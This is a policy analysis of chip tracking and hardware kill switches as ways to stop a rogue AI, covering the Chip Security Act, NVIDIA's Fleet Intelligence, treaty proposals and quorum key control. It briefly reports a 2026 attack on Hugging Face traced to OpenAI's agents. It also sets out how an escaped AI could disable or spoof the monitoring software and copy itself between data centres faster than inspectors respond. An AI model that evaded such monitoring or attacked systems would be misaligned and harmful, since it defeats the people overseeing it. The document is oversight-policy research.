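The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Senate later added it to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that authorises military spending. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, would try to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final bill. The Trump administration had discussed the provisions with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

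On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence bill, according to unnamed people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They said the text had changed very little, but Congress had not yet published it. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so some form of tracking looked likely to become law.

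### The arguments over tracking

Sponsors of the Chip Security Act justify it by pointing to China. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, backed the bill after his committee concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted NVIDIA chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the country to be tagged. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the bill because it would make export controls more effective.

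The Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning organisation, supports the bill and explains why in *The Chip Security Act*. The Center favours verifying location through a software update, which could locate a chip to within about 50 miles. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 0.8 milliseconds, there and back, must be less than 80 kilometres (50 miles) from the server that contacted it. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

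The Center also argues that tracking would allow more exports. If the US government could check where chips went, it would have less reason to refuse sales to friendly countries with a smuggling problem. The prospect of more sales gives chipmakers a serious incentive to accept tracking. Huizenga's amendment asks Commerce to recommend where export rules could become more flexible for chips with a tracking mechanism.

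The Center, like NVIDIA, says it does not want kill switches in chips. It also says the Act "explicitly forbids" them, which overstates the clause. Yet its director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed self-locking chips. The Center could support a modest law now and still want a stronger one later. But if a group founded to prevent AI catastrophes feels it has to promise that a chip law contains no kill switch, the idea must be politically very unpopular.

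The industry objects even to compulsory tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, has warned that it could be costly, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*. Two other trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association, worry that it would make US companies less competitive. Trade associations also wrote that the technology was untested, needed years of review and could not work in data centres with no outside connection.

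The complaint about isolated data centres is weak, because inspections would satisfy the law there. The claim that tracking may be impossible is also weak. According to the Center, prototypes already run on H100s, and NVIDIA itself has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The trade groups make a stronger point when they say that nobody has tried this on millions of chips in many countries. That is a good reason to introduce tracking gradually, but not to wait for proof that it works worldwide, because only worldwide use could provide that proof.

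### How NVIDIA came to require tracking

In an August 2025 post, NVIDIA rejected kill switches but supported open monitoring software that works with the user's knowledge and consent. It said that its chips "do not and should not have" a kill switch, which it compared to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced monitoring software that data-centre operators could choose to install. It would report each GPU's temperature, power use, errors and location. NVIDIA stressed that the software could read data from the GPUs but not change how they worked. The company repeated that the chips had no kill switches and added that they had no hardware tracking technology. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in 2026 and is free.

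NVIDIA gradually made monitoring less optional. In November 2026 it told cloud providers in Southeast Asia that they had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require all "neocloud" providers (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. They would use it to confirm the identity and location of their GPUs when the US export-control agency audited them. NVIDIA also said it would continue visiting customers' sites to check that the chips were still there.

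NVIDIA acted under heavy political pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with an executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing rejects the spying allegation. Huang returned 11 days later and was due to testify in Congress the week of the announcement. The Standard reported that the new requirement could meet some of the lawmakers' concerns. A year earlier, NVIDIA had enough influence to lead a successful campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have given US buyers priority for AI chips.

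NVIDIA's change shows that a chipmaker can accept a control it once resisted if a law seems likely anyway. It is much weaker evidence that the company would accept a kill switch. Fleet Intelligence is the kind of open monitoring software that NVIDIA distinguished from a hardwired switch in 2025, although a customer who has to install it has hardly consented freely.

### What Fleet Intelligence can and cannot do

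The customer installs a small program on each GPU server to collect data and send it to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* notes that customers can use the results as evidence in an audit, but that the tool is neither a built-in GPS device nor a remote off switch. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system judges location partly from communication delays. The result is only approximate, as Morales (2026) points out in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

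The strongest part of the system is a check on whether the GPU is genuine and unaltered. The GPU measures its firmware and settings and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the chip. Daily or on request, NVIDIA's service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA offers this check only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but cannot verify those chips in the same way.

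According to TechSpot, NVIDIA can see when a chip reports from the wrong country but has no technical means of deactivating it. A smuggler would prevent the chip from reporting, either by removing the program or by moving the GPU to a server without it, and the chip would keep computing. An inspector might notice that a registered chip had stopped reporting, but would then have to find it. NVIDIA also has not disclosed what it will do to a provider that refuses to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

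The software covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs by the end of November 2026. That is about 0.5% of the 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and a smaller share of those in use now.

Fleet Intelligence would mainly help the authorities find data centres if an AI went rogue. An AI with full control of a server could stop the monitoring program or try to feed it false data. The signed measurements would be harder to fake, but a failed check only produces a warning.

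A licensing system could reuse some of the technology, since Petrie's firmware design relies on signed evidence from the chip and NVIDIA's newer chips can already sign reports about themselves. A kill switch would still be a large step from there, because the chip would have to refuse to work if it received no reply. NVIDIA deliberately left out any ability to control the GPU.

### China and the H20

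China's reaction to suspected backdoors in NVIDIA's H20 chip is the clearest evidence of how foreign buyers might respond to a kill switch. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain the suspected backdoors. The United States had just agreed to let the company sell the chip in China again. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. NVIDIA says no such kill switch exists.

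NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let outsiders control them, and published its post against kill switches a few days later. Chinese officials still urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to press reports in August. H20 sales did not recover and were insignificant in the quarter that ended in October 2025. NVIDIA said that large orders had not materialised and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

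Suspicion of a kill switch may not have been the main cause. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and security fears gave officials a convenient reason to push them to do so. Officials may also have wanted a stronger position in trade talks with Washington. Later sales figures don't show which motive mattered most, because US export rules kept changing too. In the three months to October 2026, NVIDIA made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region, Eastland reports, but it had stopped selling the H200, the best chip its licences allowed.

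The dispute shows that a government can act on suspicion alone. NVIDIA could at least deny that the H20 had a kill switch. It could not deny this about a chip that openly needed licences from a foreign authority, and Chinese officials would have a much stronger argument for keeping that chip out of government and other sensitive systems. The regulator also treated tracking and remote shutdown as parts of the same threat, so when US lawmakers carefully separate the two, they may reassure NVIDIA more than they reassure Beijing.

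Chinese companies may see the risk differently from their government. The scale of smuggling suggests that many buyers in China wanted American chips despite the official warnings. They might accept a kill switch if they had no equally good alternative, or they might pay more for smuggled chips without a switch.

Buyers in other countries have so far shown some willingness to give up control over chips in exchange for access to them. In November 2026, new US rules required export licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia, said his company would install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if this helped it get approval, but he worried that the extra checks would slow sales to honest customers (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool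 To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Rudometkin's answer concerns tracking, which is much less risky for the customer than a kill switch. A failed kill switch stops the customer's data centre, while failed tracking gives an inspector a wrong report about a chip that still works. A company might accept the greater risk to get chips it couldn't otherwise buy, particularly if its contract promised compensation. A defence ministry probably would not, whatever the contract promised, because the authority holding the keys might one day be its enemy in a war.

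### Government action against rogue AI

The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch for stopping a rogue AI, or fund the development or testing of one. Foster's boot lock was not meant to stop a rogue AI either. It would have stopped a smuggled chip from working in a forbidden country, but an AI that escaped in a licensed data centre in Virginia could have kept using the chips there.

Other bills in Congress address dangerous AI systems by placing duties on their developers. For example, developers could comply with the AI Kill Switch Act by using software stops. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), a draft of the FRONTIER Act would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models. Jay Obernolte, one of the two lawmakers who wrote the draft and a Republican congressman, also co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, so the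 separation between chip bills and bills on dangerous AI does not simply reflect different lawmakers' concerns.

Government research has come closer to the engineering of a kill switch than to its use as an emergency stop for AI. DARPA has worked on building security into chips, and a kill switch would need similar protection against tampering. Huizenga's amendment would have Commerce support research on tracing chips and on how people might attack them. Neither effort tests whether an authority could stop a rogue AI by disabling its GPUs. Governments could be funding such work in secret or through small research grants, so the public bills don't rule it out.

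A government that wanted such a switch would need a much broader law than the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking chips. The law would have to cover domestic chips as well as exports, allow changes to the hardware, and give someone the power to stop a customer who had broken no rule. Congress was close to passing the Act in December 2026 partly because it did none of these things.

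## What global enforcement would require

A national law applies only to the companies and buildings under one government, and an escaped AI could keep running in any country without such a law. A worldwide kill switch would need the consent of several companies and governments, each of which could block a different part of the plan.

### Who would have to agree

| Who | What they control | What they could block by refusing |
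|---|---|---|
| Chip designers (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei) | Circuits and signed firmware | A switch in their new chips and a firmware lock on their old ones |
| Factories (TSMC, Samsung, SMIC; SK Hynix for memory) | Which designs go into production | A rule enforced at the factory gate |
| Equipment makers (ASML) | Lithography machines, spare parts and service | Pressure on factories that make chips without the switch |
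| Data-centre owners | Installation, licence requests and access to the building | Retrofits and inspections |
| United States | Most leading designers and the largest cloud companies | The whole plan |
| China | Its own designers and factories, and the chips on its territory | A switch in Chinese chips, and control of foreign chips already there |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Enforcement at the most important factories |
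| Netherlands | ASML's exports | The use of lithography machines as leverage |
| Importing states | Customs, courts and police on their territory | Inspections, retrofits and seizures |

Putting the switch into most new chips would require far fewer parties to cooperate than dealing with chips already in use. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands agreed, their companies could put it into nearly every advanced chip made outside China. Dealing with existing chips would require help from every country that has a significant number of them. Many data centres share an owner, which would make this easier. Five American companies held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

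There are two ways to get a kill switch into the world's chips. One is to require suppliers to build it in, so that buyers receive it whether or not their governments agree. The other is a treaty in which governments accept limits on their own chips and let others check that they comply.

### Imposing the switch through suppliers

The case for working through suppliers is that there are few of them. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips on processes more advanced than 14 nanometres in 2023. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold, because they all come from a handful of factories that depend on a handful of suppliers. He also thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon find a way to make AI chips without enormous factories.

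The United States has already used foreign factories' dependence on American technology to control what they sell. In August 2020 it restricted sales to Huawei of foreign-made chips that relied on American software or technology. Kellerman recounts in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that companies in Taiwan and South Korea that kept supplying Huawei risked losing access to the software and equipment they needed, and that Huawei's chip supply suffered badly. Washington could use the same threat to make foreign factories refuse designs without a kill switch.

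In January 2026 the Trump administration attached conditions to the sale of certain chips to China, according to the essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chipmakers must verify their customers' identities, certify that those customers protect the chips from theft, and have an outside laboratory confirm that the chips are no faster than reported. Few people outside the industry noticed. But these conditions mostly concern who gets the chips and how they look after them, while a kill switch would give an outsider control over a chip throughout its working life.

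A government can easily drop a rule that it imposed alone. The US AI diffusion rule, due to take effect on 15 May 2025, covered chip sales to every country. It left a few close allies almost unrestricted, kept the existing ban on sales to countries such as China and Russia, and limited very large shipments to everyone else. Before that date, the Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In December the administration announced new chip sales to China in return for 25% of the revenue, FDD (2025) reports. US prosecutors had just arrested two businessmen over a ring that allegedly smuggled chips, including NVIDIA's H200, to China.

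Chipmakers would need up to four years to develop the switch, so a mandate would have to survive at least one US election and probably a lot of lobbying. Congress could make the mandate more durable by writing it into law, though it could later amend that law.

#### China's own chips

Even a permanent US rule would not cover chips that China designs and makes itself. Companies bought about 13 million H100-equivalents worldwide in 2025, and Huawei supplied about 4% of them, or roughly 520,000. If each copy of a large model needs 8 to 16 H100-equivalents, those chips could run 32,500 to 65,000 copies.

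Huawei's chips are probably slower than average, because they made up about 6% of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 but only 4% of computing power that year, although the two figures cover different periods. Huawei has still built large machines by linking many chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of them, is on MIRI's list of systems big enough to need international monitoring.

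Experts disagree about how far behind China is in chipmaking. Ansari cites one assessment that puts it generations behind in areas such as EUV lithography. Another finds that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs, and a third puts self-sufficiency "years if not decades away". FDD described China's AI sector as still struggling in December 2025 under export controls and its own shortfalls. These judgements are partly compatible, because a country can make fairly good chips without being able to make many of them cheaply. Even a modest number of mediocre chips is a problem for an emergency stop if nobody outside China can turn them off.

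#### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Kellerman cites a median estimate of 140,000 advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. That would be about 10% of the country's capacity for training AI and 6% of its capacity for running it, but the higher estimates reach 40% and 30%. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents covers a longer period, up to the end of 2025, and amounts to about 3% of the computing power sold worldwide by then.

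Smuggling would undermine a kill switch less than it undermines an export ban, because a switch built into the circuit stays with the chip. Smuggled chips that have no switch are a harder problem. Barnett points out that they may be missing from the sales and financial records governments would use to find them.

Barnett thinks that some governments might also stockpile chips if they expected a worldwide restriction, and that governments with chips in sensitive military data centres might be unwilling to have them tracked.

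#### Whether the leverage would last

Ansari worries most that chip manufacturing may spread to more countries before the hardware is ready. If work on the switch began in December 2026, enough chips should have it by late 2034, even at the slow end of the estimate Ansari uses. Copying the whole supply chain would take more than a decade, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, which suggests that the switch would arrive shortly before the leverage from concentrated manufacturing ran out.

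That comparison is probably too optimistic. China has been working on its own chip supply chain for years, and it doesn't have to copy all of the existing one to produce enough chips for an escaped AI. Requiring a foreign-controlled switch could also speed up that work, because it is about as strict as a condition on chips can be. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model of export controls in which very strict rules lead the rival country to develop its own technology faster, while lax rules allow persistent evasion.

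Working through suppliers still looks like the best way to get a switch into most new chips, and it could start before there is a worldwide agreement. But it cannot get China to take part, locate old chips or give inspectors access to data centres.

### Agreeing on it by treaty

The most detailed treaty proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every other country. Members would ban training runs above a certain size and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

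Within 120 days, each coalition member would have to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s combined into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so very few private individuals would be affected. Each member would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving any of these chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the coalition's technical body. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

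The coalition would track new chips from the factory and ban sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If a country tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could respond with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and if those failed, with stronger measures to disrupt the project. China would not accept Taiwan as an ordinary member, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its nuclear facilities through an agreement with the United States.

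The MIRI agreement does not rely on a kill switch. Scher and colleagues argue that remote checks are immature and that owners could avoid a firmware lock by not installing the update, so inspectors first need to know where the chips are. They hope better hardware will eventually reduce the need for inspections. Until then, gathering the chips in known buildings would make them easier to disable by ordinary means. Barnett describes a similar last resort, in which states power down or disconnect their chips and invite a rival's inspectors to confirm it.

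The "Compute Pause Button" proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would combine controls in the chip with a worldwide chip registry, identity checks on buyers, export controls and limits on how many chips factories may produce. The paper compares the system to income tax, where employers withhold money from wages and auditors look for cheating later. Offline licences would similarly block forbidden training in advance, and inspectors could find and seize illegal chips afterwards.

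This proposal includes a kind of kill switch, hardware that could shut down a large cluster automatically or on a remote order if the cluster exceeded the permitted limit. But it is one measure among many, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all of the hardware parts are ready for use. A switch triggered by the size of a training run would also fail to stop a finished model running on a few chips.

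Both proposals concentrate on preventing dangerous training because controlling a model that already exists is much harder. Barnett points out that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Nobody can prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted, either. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would need more intrusive controls if a dangerous model already existed. Even the 16 H100-equivalents that owners could keep without monitoring would be enough to run one or two copies. If 1% of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents were held in groups of 16, inspectors would have to find more than 31,000 groups.

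The closest proposal to a treaty built around a kill switch is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes a scenario, intended as a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Under its "Plan A", chips in both countries' monitored data centres would eventually have cryptographic software that let either country halt them at any time, so that neither had to trust the other. Cruder kill switches would be used until the software was ready.

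### Who would hold the keys

Quorum control lets any *k* of *n* members sign an order or a licence. A low *k* makes misuse easier, because fewer members have to conspire or lose their keys to a thief. A high *k* lets a few members block everyone else, since the number needed to prevent a signature is

*n* − *k* + 1

A blocked signature leaves the chips running if members must sign a stop command to turn them off, but it shuts the chips down under a deadman's switch, which requires members' signatures to keep the chips on.

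Suppose five governments hold keys and any three can authorise an action. During an emergency, two want to stop the chips, two want to keep them running, and the fifth is undecided. If the switch needs a stop command, the chips keep running because only two governments sign it. If the chips need licences to run, they stop because only two governments sign those. The governments hold the same views in both cases, so when the fifth doesn't sign, the design of the switch determines the outcome.

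Changing the number of signatures has opposite effects in the two designs:

| Signatures required | Members needed to stop the chips with a stop command | Members needed to stop the chips by refusing licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If a stop command required all five signatures, no government could lose its chips without agreeing to it, but any one government could block an emergency stop. If chips instead needed signed licences to keep running, the same rule would let any one government shut down everybody's chips by withholding its signature. This could cost the owners about $1.2 billion a day in lost computing time.

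Governments could also use licences to single out countries. Suppose the five governments are the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea, China and India, and a licence needs three signatures. If the first three acted together, they could license each other's chips and refuse to license any in China or India. If two signatures were enough, China and India could license their own chips. But any two governments could then keep a rogue AI's chips running against the wishes of the other three, and a thief would need to steal only two keys.

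The same problem would arise if a treaty body designed for other decisions took over the keys. In the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, which could initiate action only if both agreed. Either country could therefore block an order to stop the chips or, if the chips needed council-approved licences to run, stop every chip in the world by withholding its agreement.

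A sister draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives the council 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most decisions need only a majority, so no country has a veto. But ten members must be present, so six could prevent a vote by staying away. If licences depended on that vote, a boycott would shut down the chips. The draft avoids this problem for medium-sized training runs by counting a run as approved if the agency hasn't replied or asked for more time within 30 days. But a deadman's switch has to treat silence as a refusal, or it wouldn't work on chips that nobody can reach.

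Each government would probably run a server that signed licences automatically, and would veto by turning it off. Members could agree, for example, that any one of them may halt the chips for three days, but that a longer halt needs a majority. That would allow a fast response without giving one country a permanent veto, but members would have to keep their promise to start signing again. Ansari rates such shared control as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a member doesn't respond.

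### The sovereignty objection

Many countries would object to any arrangement that let foreigners turn off their computers, even if the keys were carefully shared out. Kellerman argues that tracking chips and disabling them remotely would give the United States enormous power. American companies dominate chip design, with estimates of NVIDIA's share alone ranging from 70% to 95%, so a feature that the US government required would end up in data centres nearly everywhere. In a war, the government could plausibly order those companies to switch off chips abroad.

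The threat of turning off chips could be useful to Washington even if nobody carried it out. A government whose hospitals and armed forces depended on American chips would have to consider the switch in every trade dispute, and no US president can promise how the next one will behave. If only Washington held the keys, other countries could not turn off chips in the United States in return.

Europe's position shows how hard this dependence is to escape. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines, but most of them go to factories outside Europe, which sell the finished chips back to it. The European Union has committed €43 billion to raising its share of world chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030, and Kellerman reports that it was on course for 11.7%. Poorer countries have even less influence. Ansari cites researchers who describe a "Compute South" with little power to shape AI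 and a "Compute Desert" with almost none.

The United States can already block future chip purchases, as it did with Huawei, but the chips Huawei already had kept working. A kill switch would let the United States stop those too, all on the same day.

Sharing the keys is a better reply, but a country is safe only if it has enough allies in the quorum, as the example of China and India shows. Plan A goes further and gives China the same power as the United States. This would remove the inequality between the two largest AI powers, but not between them and other countries. Smaller countries would receive a share of computing power if they joined, which might persuade some of them.

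Mutual switches could lead to retaliatory shutdowns. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post about the scenario, describes one country deciding that the other is doing something unsafe and shutting down its most valuable investments, and the other responding in kind. The post argues that nations would be reluctant to sign without a procedure for settling disputes before anyone used the switch. This criticism seems right, and it matters more as economies come to depend on AI.

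*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A against the separate complaint that it would create a police state. The essay compares the chip rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. It estimates that the AI chip industry would go from about as regulated as the average US industry to among the most regulated 5%, and that chip prices might rise by a few percent. This is a fairly good answer to fears about surveillance, since most people would never meet an inspector. The comparison does little to answer the sovereignty objection, because a foreign government could use a kill switch to disable chips that a buyer already owns, which it can't do with medicine.

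The remaining reply to countries that now object is that a rogue AI would threaten them too. If their governments came to believe this, they might accept a loss of control over their chips that they would refuse today. They would still have reason to prefer measures that didn't give that control to a foreign power.

### What nuclear inspection does and does not support

Advocates of a treaty often cite nuclear inspection, which is a good precedent for registers and site visits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. But the agency works with the consent of its member states and, as Ansari points out, has no power to disable a nuclear plant remotely. Inspectors report missing material, and governments decide what to do. A foreign-controlled kill switch would give outsiders a power over a country's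 chips that the IAEA does not have over its reactors.

Nuclear enforcement also allows more time to act, because making a weapon from diverted material takes considerable time, while an AI could copy itself to another data centre in minutes. Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors might need up to 12 hours to reach a site from the nearest international airport, which is reasonable for catching a forbidden training run but slow for stopping an AI that is already spreading.

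Participation would also have to be broader than in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. Despite those exceptions, the treaty probably limited the number of nuclear powers. But Scher and colleagues think that even one outsider with a superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

An arrangement closer to the nuclear model would let each government hold the keys to the chips on its own territory. Foreign inspectors would only check that the switch worked, perhaps by watching a test on a sample of machines. This would remove most of the sovereignty objection. It would work better against a rogue AI than against smuggling or an arms race, because a government would usually want to stop an AI that nobody controlled but might welcome smuggled chips.

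If new computing power kept going to the same countries as before, the United States and China could together stop about 82% of the world's total. That would leave 9 million of 50 million H100-equivalents running, so other countries would have to join. A government might also hesitate to turn off its chips if it doubted the evidence or feared that its rivals would leave theirs running.

Inspectors could reduce that fear but not remove it, because the parties would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and each other's initial declaration of how many chips they had. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that monitoring can show whether someone has broken an agreement but cannot give a country a reason to stay in it as technology and leaders change. Plan A's mutual switch provides one reason to stay, because a country that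 cheated could lose its own computing power. With national keys, countries would lose this deterrent, but more governments might sign the agreement.

### What the United States and China have discussed

The AI plans that Washington and Beijing published within three days of each other in July 2025 differed sharply. According to Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?*, the American plan aimed at dominance through innovation, lighter regulation and exports of US technology, while China's called for collaboration and international dialogue on standards. The difference may have been partly in presentation, since the country that is behind has more to gain from cooperation.

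By autumn 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

A direct line between governments for reporting AI incidents could be useful in an emergency. Tracing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents took several days, even though both companies were American. If a Chinese company had been the victim, a direct line might have prevented Beijing from mistaking an escaped AI for a US attack. But telling a rival about an incident is a much smaller commitment than registering chips or admitting inspectors, and sharing the power to turn chips off would be a larger commitment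 than either.

The think tank IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement and to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Their support is significant because their own companies would have to slow down, although asking to pace research does not mean they endorse kill switches.

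Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now thinks that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, according to a summary of his interview published by Rodriguez and Cox. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If the United States took this approach with a kill switch, it could begin with the roughly 72% of AI computing power that has gone to its own territory, and China would not have to accept an American key. The US government would first have to persuade American companies to accept a switch that their Chinese competitors did not yet have.
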